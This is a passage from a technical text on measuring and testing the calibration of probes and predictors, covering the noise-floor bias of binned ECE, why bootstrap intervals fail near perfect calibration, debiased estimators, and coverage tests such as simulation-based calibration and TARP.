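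Some researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to large errors. This version is called the $\ell_2$ ECE. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, derive an exact result for the squared version, again for a calibrated predictor with uniform probabilities. Its expected value before taking the root is

$$\frac{K}{6n}\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n\right),$$

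which is 0.0083 for 200 examples and 10 bins. The square root of that is 0.091.

### Resampling adds the noise a second time

The bootstrap treats the test sample as if it were the whole population. The probe's true ECE is zero, but its ECE in the sample is 0.07 because of chance gaps between confidence and accuracy. Each resample adds new, independent chance gaps of about the same size. This roughly doubles the variance of each gap and raises the average ECE by a factor of nearly $\sqrt{2}$, so the bootstrap distribution is centred near 0.10.

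A percentile interval for this ECE never contains zero in practice, because that would require many resamples in which the observed frequency exactly equals the average stated probability in every bin. The nominal 95% interval therefore has 0% coverage for a perfectly calibrated probe. Coverage can also be poor for miscalibrated probes. By a chi-squared approximation with equal noise in every bin, the coverage of a 95% percentile interval for the $\ell_2$ version stays below 50% until the true value reaches roughly 0.12.

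Subtracting an estimate of the bias can leave much of it in place. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a correction that simulates new observed frequencies around the actual ones, measures how much this raises ECE on average, and subtracts that increase from the original ECE. In the example, the simulated noise raises ECE from 0.07 to about 0.10. Subtracting this 0.03 increase leaves about 0.04, more than half of the original bias.

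### Binning bias in simulated image classifiers

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) measured how far binned ECE is from the true calibration error under realistic conditions. They took ten sets of published image-classifier outputs, covering four architectures and three datasets. For each set, they fitted a beta distribution to the confidence scores and a smooth rising curve to the accuracy at each score. Together, the two fits define an artificial classifier whose true calibration error can be computed. They drew 1,000 simulated test sets at each sample size and compared the average measured error with the true one, using the $\ell_2$ version of ECE and usually 15 bins.

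The bias can go in either direction. With unlimited data, binning underestimates the error because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel. The predictor with outputs near 0.5, described earlier, is an extreme case. With limited data, the noise floor raises the measured error, and this effect grows with the number of bins. The number of bins that balances the two biases increases with sample size. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, for which the standard measure could be off by 2 percentage points even with 5,000 examples.

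With 200 examples, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of confidence scores. Roelofs and colleagues also estimated that a test for miscalibration with fewer than 500 examples could reliably detect only true errors above 10%, and that detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples.

Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a method that uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. When they used ECE to choose among three ways of recalibrating each classifier, this method led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true value for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard measure. Biased estimates of ECE can therefore lead to choosing the wrong recalibration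 method. These were image classifiers with very skewed confidence scores, so the sizes of the biases do not carry over directly to probes.

Roelofs and colleagues focused on bias, reasoning that resampling can estimate the variance. But an interval depends on more than the variance, and later simulations showed that resampling often puts the interval in the wrong place.

### A confidence interval that allows for zero

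Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, start from an estimate without the noise floor. Squaring the average of $u_i$ in a bin produces two kinds of terms. The squares $u_i^2$ are positive whatever the calibration. The products $u_iu_j$ of two different cases average zero if the probe is calibrated. Their estimate of the squared error keeps only the products:

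$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k-1}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in \text{bin } k\\ i\neq j}}u_iu_j.$$

For a calibrated probe, $T$ averages zero and is often negative.

Computing an interval also requires the spread of $T$, which depends on whether the probe is calibrated. Suppose a bin has a true gap $g$ and a measured gap $g+e$, where the error $e$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The squared measured gap is $g^2+2ge+e^2$. If $g$ is not zero, the largest error term is $2ge$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $g$ is zero, only $e^2$ remains, and it shrinks as $1/n$. A formula that is right for miscalibrated probes therefore gives the wrong spread for calibrated ones. The bootstrap has the same problem because it treats the measured gap $g+e$ as the true gap, and $g+e$ is almost never exactly zero.

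Sun and colleagues build a normal-theory interval for a miscalibrated model, adjust it to exclude negative values, and include zero in it whenever $T$ is below a cutoff calculated for a calibrated model. With 100 examples, two classes and bins 0.05 wide, the cutoff for a 90% interval is about 0.0105 by their formula, so an estimated $\ell_2$ ECE below about 10% is compatible with perfect calibration.

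#### The simulations

They tested the method on three kinds of artificial data, with 100 examples per dataset and 1,000 datasets at each level of miscalibration. In the first, the predicted probabilities were uniform, and the true log-odds were $\beta$ times the predicted log-odds. The model is calibrated at $\beta = 1$, while at $\beta = 0$ the outcomes are coin flips regardless of the prediction, and the $\ell_2$ ECE works out to about 29%. They ran 21 values of $\beta$ between these extremes. The second kind was the same, except that most predicted probabilities were close to 1. The third had ten classes, with up to 0.1 of probability moved from the most likely class to the second most likely.

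The bootstrap's nominal 90% intervals had coverage significantly below 90% for models with small calibration error. The new intervals had valid coverage in all three settings, and also when Sun and colleagues repeated the simulations with 1,000 examples. Changing the number of bins rarely affected coverage, except that it fell below the target for the second kind of data with the coarsest bins.

Bootstrapping the debiased estimate doesn't solve the problem, because a resample often contains the same case twice. The product of a case with its own copy is $u_i^2$, one of the terms that debiasing was meant to remove. Averaged over resamples, $T$ equals the ordinary biased estimate on the original data, so debiasing removes the bias from resampling noise but not the bias from noise in the original sample.

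#### Opposite conclusions from one test set

Sun and colleagues also applied both methods to a published model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data. The estimated calibration error was 4.52%, with an interval of 2.97% to 11.30% from the bootstrap and 0% to 8.27% from their method. A researcher using the bootstrap interval would conclude that the model is miscalibrated, because the interval excludes zero, while one using their interval would conclude that the data are compatible with perfect calibration.

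The bootstrap interval extends 6.8 points above the estimate and 1.6 points below it, which fits the upward shift that resampling causes. Its lower end would be evidence against perfect calibration only if intervals of this kind usually included zero for calibrated models, but the simulations indicate that they don't. The other interval includes zero by design whenever an estimate this small could easily come from a calibrated model. It also includes 8%, so it doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. The two intervals overlap from 2.97% to 8.27% and differ mainly in whether they exclude zero.

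In a second example, four language models answered 100 multiple-choice questions on business ethics and stated their confidence in each answer. Their ordinary ECEs with 20 bins were 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. A reader who took these figures at face value might have concluded that all four models were miscalibrated, but only the first was significantly so by the new method.

#### Continued recommendations of the bootstrap

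*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) still recommends the bootstrap for calibration measures because it is robust and easy to implement. Unlike the one above, its procedure retrains the predictor and the recalibration step on resampled data, then evaluates each version on held-out test data. This measures how much the result depends on the training sample, which matters for a claim about a training recipe rather than one fitted probe. But if every version uses the same test set, the interval leaves out the error from that set's chance gaps, which all versions share. Retraining also doesn't lower the noise floor.

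### Tests of perfect calibration

A researcher who only needs to know whether a measured ECE could be due to chance can use consistency resampling, which keeps the stated probabilities and draws new outcomes from them. A case with a stated probability of 0.7 becomes "yes" in 70% of draws, so every simulated dataset comes from a calibrated probe. Some versions also resample the stated probabilities. In the example with 200 examples and 10 bins, about 5% of simulated datasets have an ECE above 0.10, so a measured ECE of 0.12 would be evidence of miscalibration but 0.07 would not. The test has the correct false rejection rate but low power. If the probabilities are off by 5 points in every bin, it rejects calibration only about one time in five.

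#### T-Cal and the choice of bins

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tests calibration using nearly the same debiased estimate. It assumes that the calibration error changes smoothly with the stated probability, and proves that some such assumption is necessary because no test can reliably detect errors that vary arbitrarily fast. For errors with a bounded slope, the best number of bins grows as $n^{2/5}$, or about 8 for 200 examples and 40 for 10,000. The smallest detectable ECE then shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many examples, compared with four times for a shortfall in coverage. Because the smoothness is seldom known, an adaptive version runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and divides the permitted false-positive rate among the runs.

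"T-Cal: An Optimal Test for the Calibration of Predictive Models" compares T-Cal with two older tests on simulated errors that alternate rapidly between overconfidence and underconfidence. One older test uses ordinary ECE with a fixed number of bins. The other fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the stated log-odds and checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. T-Cal had the most power, and only its power increased when the sample grew from 2,000 to 10,000 examples. The simulated errors favour T-Cal because they average out within wide bins and barely affect a fitted slope. The logistic regression test should do much better on a probe that is overconfident throughout, because it estimates only two quantities.

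Lee and colleagues also show that debiasing can change which model looks better. They construct a miscalibrated model whose biased ECE is lower on average than a calibrated model's. The true probabilities are more extreme than the stated ones, so the outcomes vary less, which lowers the noise floor by more than the real calibration error adds to the ECE.

On 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, measured expected calibration error (ECE) was a poor guide to whether a classifier would pass a calibration test. One recalibrated network passed with an ECE of 1.13%, while another failed with an ECE of 0.62%. The test was T-Cal, except for classifiers with only a few distinct outputs, where binomial tests replaced it.

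#### Kernel and rank tests

Kernel tests don't use bins. They multiply the differences $u_i$ and $u_j$ for pairs of cases and give more weight to pairs with similar stated probabilities. If the probe is calibrated, the weighted average of these products is zero apart from chance variation. The researcher has to choose the weighting function instead of the bins. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) gives a rejection threshold that is valid for any distribution of the data. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) extends the approach to any model that outputs a probability distribution, which would include a probe that returns a distribution for a numerical latent.

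Chatterjee and Barber's test sorts the cases by stated probability and multiplies each difference by the next one in the list:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}u_{(i)}\,u_{(i+1)},$$

where $u_{(i)}$ belongs to the case with the $i$-th smallest probability. Neighbours in the list have nearly the same stated probability, so if the probe is overconfident there, both differences tend to have the same sign. The test rejects when $\sqrt{n}\,R$, divided by the root of the average of $p_i^2(1-p_i)^2$, exceeds 1.645. It has no settings to tune, and with enough data it detects any kind of miscalibration. On average, $R$ never overestimates the squared ECE, and it falls short by little unless the error oscillates rapidly.

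In simulations, Chatterjee and Barber found that this test had about as much power as a kernel test using all pairs of cases, and was orders of magnitude faster. But the simulated fault was severe, since many cases had stated probabilities near 1 even though the event almost never happened in them.

For milder faults, using only neighbouring pairs costs power. The next table gives the $\ell_2$ ECE at which each test would reject about half the time at a 5% error rate. It assumes uniform probabilities and an error that is nearly constant within each bin:

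| Examples | Debiased estimate, 10 bins | Rank test | Kernel test, distribution-free threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 15% | at least 49% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 10% | at least 33% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 5% | at least 19% |

The rank test behaves like a binned test with $n/2$ bins. This helps it detect rapidly varying errors, but it needs 16 times as many examples to halve the smallest ECE it can detect. Smooth overconfidence is probably more common in probes than oscillating errors, so a few wide bins are usually the better choice for a small test set. The kernel column shows how conservative the test is when its threshold must hold for every distribution. In practice, researchers get a less conservative threshold by resampling, as Chatterjee and Barber did in their comparison.

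#### Subsampling and sample splitting

Subsampling draws smaller sets from the data without replacement and rescales their spread to the full sample size. It avoids some failures of the bootstrap, but the rescaling requires knowing how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, which for ECE depends on whether the probe is calibrated. The HulC splits the data into a few batches and uses the range of their estimates as the interval. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, subsampling and an adaptive version of the HulC both reached the target coverage, but their intervals were much wider than the new interval Sun and colleagues proposed, especially at small ECE, and had less power to detect miscalibration. The new interval had almost the same power as T-Cal.

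#### Signed measures

The bootstrap has less trouble with measures that can err in both directions, such as the calibration intercept and slope from the logistic regression above. A calibrated probe has a slope of 1, and chance can push the estimate to either side. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) derives large-sample coverage for a family of bootstrap intervals for these measures, in which a weight $c$ multiplies the bootstrap spread. Nominal 95% intervals have a limiting coverage of $2\Phi(1.96c)-1$, which is 95% at $c = 1$ and about 88% at $c = 0.8$. Its simulation results were less consistent when the data contained few events per predictor. The slope and intercept cannot reveal every fault, but they show whether a probe is overconfident overall, and an ordinary interval around them is meaningful.

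### Comparing two probes

Researchers often want to show that one probe is better calibrated than another on the same test cases. Comparing two separate intervals discards information because both probes are scored against the same outcomes. For example, if the test set happens to contain too many "yes" cases, both probes are affected.

Paired resampling preserves the correlation between the two probes' sampling errors. Each resample draws one list of cases, computes both probes' scores on it and records the difference. The interval's endpoints are percentiles of those differences. In an invented example, each score has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.013, so a difference of 0.03 is 2.4 standard errors from zero. Resampling the two probes separately would treat their errors as independent and give a standard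 error of 0.028. The same difference would then be 1.1 standard errors from zero and would not be detected.

Two separate intervals can still show which version of a network has the lower error when they are far apart. On CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, Sun and colleagues estimated an error of 5.20% (4.26% to 5.99%) for one network after temperature scaling and 7.66% (6.80% to 8.43%) after training with a different loss function. A third version had an error of 5.58% (4.63% to 6.38%). Its interval overlaps the first so much that only a paired comparison could show which of the two is better.

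Pairing does not remove the noise floor from ordinary ECE. With 200 examples and 10 bins, the average measured ECE is about 0.070 for a calibrated probe and about 0.082 for one whose probabilities are off by 5 points in every bin. The measured difference is therefore roughly 1 point when the true difference is 5, and a paired interval will be centred on the measured difference. Squared gaps avoid this problem. The expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the noise variance, which cancels in the difference if it is the same for both probes, but not if one probe gives much more extreme probabilities than the other. The debiased estimate handles that case, although its bootstrap intervals may still be unreliable when both probes are close to perfect calibration.

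*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses paired resampling to compare the worst-calibrated slice of a test set with the whole set. It measures calibration error in both with smooth ECE, which replaces bins with a moving average, and recomputes the difference in each resample while keeping the slice fixed. Many of the resulting intervals exclude zero. However, smooth ECE, like binned ECE, is never negative, and its estimate is noisier on a small slice than on the full test set, so chance alone will tend to make the slice look worse.

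### Resamples in which the metric is undefined

A resample can also lack the cases that a metric requires. An example concerning accuracy, not calibration, comes from *PRISM*, in which Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of three language models to predict unsafe tool calls. They chose the layer with the highest balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions over the two classes and so needs at least one case of each. The validation data came from 11 families of related scenarios, and they resampled whole families. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, only two of 2,560 responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family.

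Of 10,000 resamples, 3,491 contained a single class, which left the metric undefined. This is close to the expected proportion, since the chance that 11 draws with replacement from 11 families all miss one particular family is $(10/11)^{11}$, or about 35%. More resamples would not have changed the proportion.

Bonás and colleagues excluded the undefined resamples and reported how many there were. Omitting that count would have been misleading, because every remaining resample contains the one family with unsafe responses. The interval therefore applies only to samples that include that family, and it provides almost no information about how the probe would perform on unsafe responses from other families. They warn that even a narrow interval is limited evidence here. Their intervals also don't account for the choice of layer; doing so would require repeating the selection inside each resample.

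The calibration slope and intercept are also undefined in a resample where every outcome is the same, because logistic regression then has no finite intercept. ECE always returns a number, which can hide the problem. If a bin holds three of the test cases, about 5% of resamples will contain none of them, and ECE will then skip that bin without warning.

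## Coverage experiments in which the true latent is known

An experimenter who writes the program that generates the texts knows each text's latent and can produce as many held-out examples as a test needs. In many such testbeds, Bayes' rule also gives the exact distribution of the latent given the text. Averaging over that distribution estimates coverage more precisely than counting how often the true latent is covered. Most of the testbed studies described here instead used the exact distribution to measure how closely a probe or a network comes to the ideal answer.

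### Four kinds of testbed

A hidden Markov model produces symbols from a state that the reader of the symbols never sees. At each step the state changes at random, from $r$ to $s$ with probability $T(s \mid r)$, and the new state emits a symbol $o$ with probability $E(o \mid s)$. Let $b_t(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ given the first $t$ symbols. Before symbol $t$ arrives, state $s$ has probability

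$$a_t(s) = \sum_{r} b_{t-1}(r)\,T(s \mid r).$$

Bayes' rule then multiplies this by the chance that state $s$ would emit the symbol $o_t$, and divides by the total over all states:

$$b_t(s) = \frac{a_t(s)\,E(o_t \mid s)}{\sum_{r} a_t(r)\,E(o_t \mid r)}.$$

The belief state is the list of probabilities $b_t$. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used a three-state model and a small transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on the model's output in 2024. They computed the belief state for every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted each sequence by its probability, and fitted linear probes to the activations. Averaging over every possible sequence leaves no sampling error, so a coverage figure from this testbed would be exact for that network and those lengths.

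They scored the probes by squared error and by whether editing an activation along a probe's directions changed the network's predictions as the new belief implied. An unregularized probe had a squared error of 0.0001, against 0.004 for a regularized one, but its error after edits was about 110 times as large. A probe can therefore read a latent accurately from directions that the network hardly uses, and good coverage would not rule this out.

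Regression provides a continuous latent. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), each sequence has three regression weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network receives six input-output pairs with noise of variance 0.25 and predicts the output for a new input. The formulas for Bayesian linear regression given earlier, with $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, give the exact answer. The same study includes transformers trained on hidden Markov models with five states, with new transition and emission probabilities drawn for every sequence so that memorizing could not help.

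Agarwal and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with the exact ones. On hidden Markov models, the total variation distance averaged 0.018 over 2,000 held-out sequences. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If the network gives a set 90%, the exact probability of that set is therefore within 1.8 points of 90% on average. A small distance from the posterior thus guarantees good average coverage. However, a probe that ignores the text and always returns the prior has exact coverage no matter how far it is from the posterior, so good coverage does not imply a small distance.

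Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, used a yes-or-no latent with two visible effects. Each effect matches the latent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. When that probability is 0.8, one positive effect makes a positive latent 80% likely, two positive effects make it 94% likely, and two conflicting effects leave it at 50%. They trained 45 networks of about 4,000 parameters each, with 15 training seeds per design, and measured how far the predictions were from the exact conditional probabilities. That many seeds would be enough to estimate how much a probe's coverage varies between networks.

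The fourth kind of experiment uses simulated recordings. In *Inferring Neural Activity Changes under Recording Uncertainty with Transformers and Variational Inference*, Chapagain and Chapagain (2026) drew firing rates for imaginary neurons, simulated the spike counts and checked whether credible intervals contained the rates. They tested interval coverage, whereas the three studies above scored decoding error or distance from the posterior.

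### The latent drawn and the exact posterior

Suppose the experimenter draws a coin bias of 0.42, and the text shows 35 heads in 100 flips. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior is Beta(36, 66), which has a mean of 0.353 and a standard deviation of 0.047. The probe's target could be the latent, 0.42, or a feature of the posterior, such as its mean. The text fully determines the posterior mean, so an interval for the mean needs to account only for the probe's reading error. An interval for the latent must also account for the uncertainty about the bias that remains after 100 flips.

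These intervals are not interchangeable. Suppose a probe estimates the posterior mean with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is half the posterior's. Its 90% interval for the posterior mean then contains the latent only 54% of the time. An interval wide enough to contain the latent 90% of the time contains the posterior mean more than 99.9% of the time. Belief-state probes are meant to estimate the posterior, so an experimenter who adds intervals to one has to say whether they are meant to contain the posterior mean or the latent.

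A probe can have correct coverage of the latent even if the network doesn't compute the exact posterior. If a network ignored half the flips, a probe on its activations would make larger errors, but it could still have exactly 90% coverage with wider intervals. Coverage measures only whether the probe's stated uncertainty matches its errors, while distance from the exact posterior depends on both the network's inference and how accurately the probe decodes it.

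### Averaging posterior mass instead of counting hits

For a given text $x$, the probe's interval is fixed, and the latent behind the text is a random draw from the exact posterior $p(z \mid x)$. The probability of a hit is therefore the posterior mass inside the interval:

$$M(x) = \int_{l(x)}^{u(x)} p(z \mid x)\,dz.$$

For the text with 35 heads, an interval from 0.30 to 0.46 has a mass of 0.86. Counting records a 1 or a 0 for this text, depending on which bias the experimenter happened to draw. Averaging records 0.86. Both methods have the same expected value, the probe's coverage $C$, but not the same variance:

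$$\underbrace{C(1-C)}_{\text{variance of a hit}} = \mathrm{Var}(M) + E\bigl[M(1-M)\bigr].$$

$\mathrm{Var}(M)$ is the real variation between texts. The other term is random variation from drawing the latent, which averaging removes. The ratio of $\mathrm{Var}(M)$ to $C(1-C)$ would be the correlation between two hits if the experimenter drew two latents for the same text.

How much this saves depends on the size of the probe's errors relative to the posterior. For normal posteriors, and intervals with an overall coverage of 90%, 100 texts give:

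| Probe's reading error, in posterior standard deviations | Standard error, counting hits | Standard error, averaging mass | Texts that counting needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 0.5 points | about 3,900 |
| 1 | 3.0 points | 1.2 points | about 620 |
| 2 | 3.0 points | 2.0 points | about 230 |

In the middle row, telling 90% coverage from 85% takes about 42 texts by the normal approximation, compared with 253 when the experimenter counts hits. If the probe returned the exact posterior, every interval would contain exactly 90% of the posterior mass and the estimate would have no error. If the text almost determines the latent, nearly all the posterior mass is either inside the interval or outside it, so averaging is no better than counting.

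The posterior must use the same prior and generating process as the test texts. A mistake in either biases the average mass, but the hits remain valid. Counting hits as well is therefore an easy check on the code, since the two estimates should agree to within the standard error of the count.

The same substitution helps with yes-or-no latents. In the earlier example with 200 cases and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated probe had a measured ECE of about 0.07 because of chance variation in the outcomes. If the experimenter replaces each outcome with its exact probability, a probe that returns the exact posterior has a measured ECE of zero.

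When a posterior has no formula but can be sampled, the share of $m$ draws that fall inside the interval estimates the posterior mass $M$ there. The variance of this estimate per text is $\mathrm{Var}(M) + E[M(1-M)]/m$.

### Quantile probes and a language model's own forecasts

Piskorz and colleagues used this kind of average for their quantile-regression probes, but they measured coverage against the language model's own forecast distribution rather than the posterior of a latent behind the series. For each number series, they drew 100 continuations from the model and recorded the share that fell inside the probe's interval.

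Each probe read layers 25 to 32 of Llama-2-7B, which together supplied 32,768 numbers. The four synthetic datasets held between about 18,000 and 60,000 series, with a tenth used as test data. Coverage of the 90% intervals was 90.5% to 91.3%, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Coverage was 48.2% to 52.7% for the 50% intervals and 95.4% to 96.1% for the 95% intervals.

With about 1,800 test series in the smallest dataset, one sample per series would give a standard error of 0.7 points. If all 180,000 samples were independent, it would be 0.07. The reported standard error of 0.3 implies that the samples carry as much information as about 9,000 independent ones, which is still enough to detect small errors in coverage. The highest coverage, 91.3%, is about four standard errors above the nominal 90%, although an excess of 1.3 points hardly matters in practice. Probes on another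 model, Phi-3.5-mini, covered 87.3% on the dataset with the largest numbers, about nine standard errors below 90%.

These standard errors may be too small, because the series were not all independent. Piskorz and colleagues took up to 120 subsequences from each synthetic curve, so the 33,600 subsequences they generated at each scale came from only 280 curves. They split the data at random, which can put pieces of one curve in both the training and test sets. The 82.1% coverage on collections absent from training is a better estimate for new data.

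Piskorz and colleagues measured interval coverage only against the language model's samples, although they also had the true next number in each synthetic series. They compared point predictions with that number, and the probe's mean squared error was 0.0562, close to the 0.0555 for the language model's own mean.

### Sixty-four pairs of simulated recordings

Chapagain and Chapagain study whether a neuron's firing rate has changed between two days. The probes in their mouse data are electrodes, and the latent is a property of a recording, so this is not an experiment on an artificial network's activations. One of their four methods has the form of a neural network probe, since it fits a distribution to features from a transformer with fixed weights, but its purpose is to infer firing rates, not to find out what the transformer represents.

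Each simulated recording had parameters drawn from a prior and spike counts in 174 ten-second bins, with a hidden state that made neighbouring counts similar. The target for each of 64 separate pairs, formed from 128 recordings, was the logarithm of the ratio between the two average rates. Two of the methods used variational inference, which fits an approximate posterior by optimization, and two used pretrained transformers.

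Observed coverage of the nominal 90% intervals ranged from 76.6% to 84.4%, or 49 to 54 hits in 64. The 95% Wilson interval for coverage is 64.9% to 85.2% with 49 hits and 73.6% to 91.3% with 54. The Wilson interval included 90% for three of the four methods. This requires at least 53 hits, so those three methods must each have had 53 or 54.

A one-sided exact binomial test at the 5% level rejects a nominal 90% interval if it misses the true value at least 12 times in 64. The method with 15 misses fails, and a method with true 90% coverage would have 15 or more misses only 0.14% of the time. The other methods pass with 10 or 11 misses, but the test could easily have failed to detect a serious shortfall in their coverage. It detects a true coverage of 85% only 25% of the time and a true coverage of 80% only 65% of the time. Its power reaches 80% only when true coverage falls to 77.6%.

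All four methods fell short of 90% coverage, but they were tested on the same pairs, so their results are not independent. Still, if each method's true coverage were at least 90%, the chance of all four missing at least 10 times would be at most about 10%, however strongly their errors were correlated. Chapagain and Chapagain conclude that their simulations do not establish 90% coverage for rate changes, and they treat agreement between the methods on mouse data as a model-based criterion instead of a calibrated one.

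They also compared the methods on mouse recordings, using long sampling runs as reference posteriors. Seven of these runs passed the convergence checks. The more flexible variational method was closest to the reference in all seven, but its coverage in the simulated pairs was also below 90%. For the parameter that describes how long fluctuations in firing last, one transformer method had better coverage than this variational method. However, its intervals were typically 99% as wide as the prior's, so they gave almost no information about the recording.

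### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the true latent's position in the whole predicted distribution instead of whether an interval at one nominal level contains it. The experimenter draws a latent from the prior, generates a text from it, and takes $L$ draws from the probe's predicted distribution for that text. The number of draws below the true latent is its rank, which ranges from 0 to $L$.

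If the probe returns the exact posterior, the true latent and the $L$ draws come from the same distribution given the text. The true latent is then equally likely to take any of the $L+1$ ranks, so a histogram of ranks over many texts should be flat. If the probe's distributions are too narrow, the latent often lies beyond most of the draws and ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, ranks pile up in the middle. If the predictions are consistently too low, the histogram slopes toward the high ranks.

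#### The correction for a finite number of draws

An experimenter can also compute coverage from the ranks, by counting a hit when the rank divided by $L$ is between 0.05 and 0.95. With few draws, the result for a perfect posterior is not 90%. Akbari (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog*, works this out for 50 draws. The limits are then 2.5 and 47.5, so the ranks from 3 to 47 count as hits. These are 45 of the 51 possible ranks, and the expected coverage is

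$$\frac{45}{51} = 88.2\%.$$

The binary-star audit includes a neural network that returns a distribution for each of six properties of a star's spectrum. On clean simulated spectra, the network's coverage averaged 87.9% over four training seeds, which matches the corrected figure even though it is below the 90% target.

Ignoring the correction produces false alarms, more often in larger tests. By the normal approximation, a nominal 5% test against 90% coverage, using 50 draws, would reject a perfect posterior about 28% of the time with 300 test cases and about 72% of the time with 1,510. The coverage error shrinks with more draws, to 0.1 percentage points with 100 (91 of 101 ranks), and disappears when $L+1$ is a multiple of 20. With 99 draws, for instance, exactly 90 of the 100 ranks count as hits. The correction applies only when the draws set the ends of the interval. Piskorz and colleagues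 use draws to measure the mass inside a fixed interval, which causes no such bias.

#### A small fault in the star spectra

Akbari then added a false excess of blue light to the test spectra, at most 2% of the local brightness, without retraining the network. Average coverage over the six properties fell only from 87.9% to 85.4%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the ranks and a uniform one, gave a p-value below 0.00001 for at least one property in all four seeds.

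Averaging explains this contrast as much as the use of ranks does. Most of the undercoverage was in the relative brightness of the companion star, which had 79% coverage. With 300 test spectra, that is about five standard errors below 88.2%, so a single-level test of this property alone would also have detected the fault. An average over several latents can hide a severe failure on one of them. With a 10% excess, coverage of the companion's brightness fell to about 8%, while coverage of the main star's leading property was still 84.5%.

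### Tests with random reference points

Simulation-based calibration examines one latent at a time. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, introduced a test for all the latents together, called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points):

1. Draw the latents, generate the text and take many draws from the probe's distribution.
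2. Choose a random reference point in the space of possible latents.
3. Compute $f$, the share of draws that are closer to the reference point than the true latents are.
4. Repeat for many texts and compare the distribution of $f$ with a uniform one.

The draws that are closer to the reference point than the true value is lie in a ball around that point, so each case tests a credible region in a random place. The method needs only draws and distances. In one experiment, Lemos and colleagues applied it to reconstructed galaxy images with 256 unknown values. With 500 simulations, it distinguished an exact sampler from a subtly biased one.

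The usual alternative for several latents is the highest-density region, the smallest region with the stated probability. Such regions can have correct coverage at every level even when the posterior is wrong. Lemos and colleagues constructed a bias that varied with the position of the latent and left highest-density coverage unchanged, but TARP detected it. They also proved that an estimator equals the true posterior if its TARP coverage is correct at every level for every way of placing the reference points as a function of the data. A finite test with one way of placing the points cannot establish that the two are equal.

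TARP's reference points must depend on the data for the test to detect a probe that always returns the prior. Such a probe passes simulation-based calibration, because its draws and the true latent both come from the prior. Lemos and colleagues found that it also passed TARP when they chose the reference points without looking at the data, but failed when they placed each point near the first observation. The transformer method whose intervals were 99% as wide as the prior's is close to always returning the prior.

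### Sensitivity to bias and to wrong width

The next table gives the approximate number of independent examples each test needs for 80% power at a 5% error rate, for a single numerical latent. The numbers are calculated assuming normal errors, predicted distributions that are narrow compared with the latent's range, and latents and reference points spread evenly over that range. The calculations for the rank test and TARP use a chi-squared test on ten equal bins of the ranks or of $f$.

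| Fault | Coverage at the 90% level | Ranks | TARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals 12% too narrow | 250 | 610 | 610 |
| All predictions too low by 0.3 stated standard deviations | 2,500 | 180 | 5,600 |
| All predictions too close to the middle of the range by 0.3 stated standard deviations | 2,500 | 5,600 | 650 |

The single-level test is the most sensitive to intervals of the wrong width, because it tests for nothing else. It is poor at detecting bias. When every prediction is too low, more latents lie above their intervals but fewer lie below, so coverage falls only from 90% to 88.5%. The rank test easily detects this bias from the excess of high ranks.

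TARP barely detects a constant bias because the reference point lies below the latent as often as above it. The excess therefore appears near $f = 1$ in half the cases and near $f = 0$ in the other half, and most of it cancels. Placing every reference point at the lower end of the range prevents this cancellation, since $f$ is then the rank divided by the number of draws.

The third fault is plausible for regularized probes, which pull their predictions toward the average. An exact posterior mean also tends to be closer to the middle than the latent is, so only the pull beyond that is a fault. This excess pull gives high latents ranks that are too high and low latents ranks that are too low, and these errors cancel in the histogram. TARP detects this fault better because the reference point usually lies on the same side of the latent as the middle of the range. Placing every reference point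 at the middle would reduce the number of examples needed from about 650 to about 180.

The choice of statistic also matters. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. This gap is 0.12 when all predictions are too low by 0.3 standard deviations, but only 0.03 when intervals are 12% too narrow. An experimenter who relies on this test alone could easily miss the overconfidence that a coverage test is meant to find.

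## Layer searches in published probe studies

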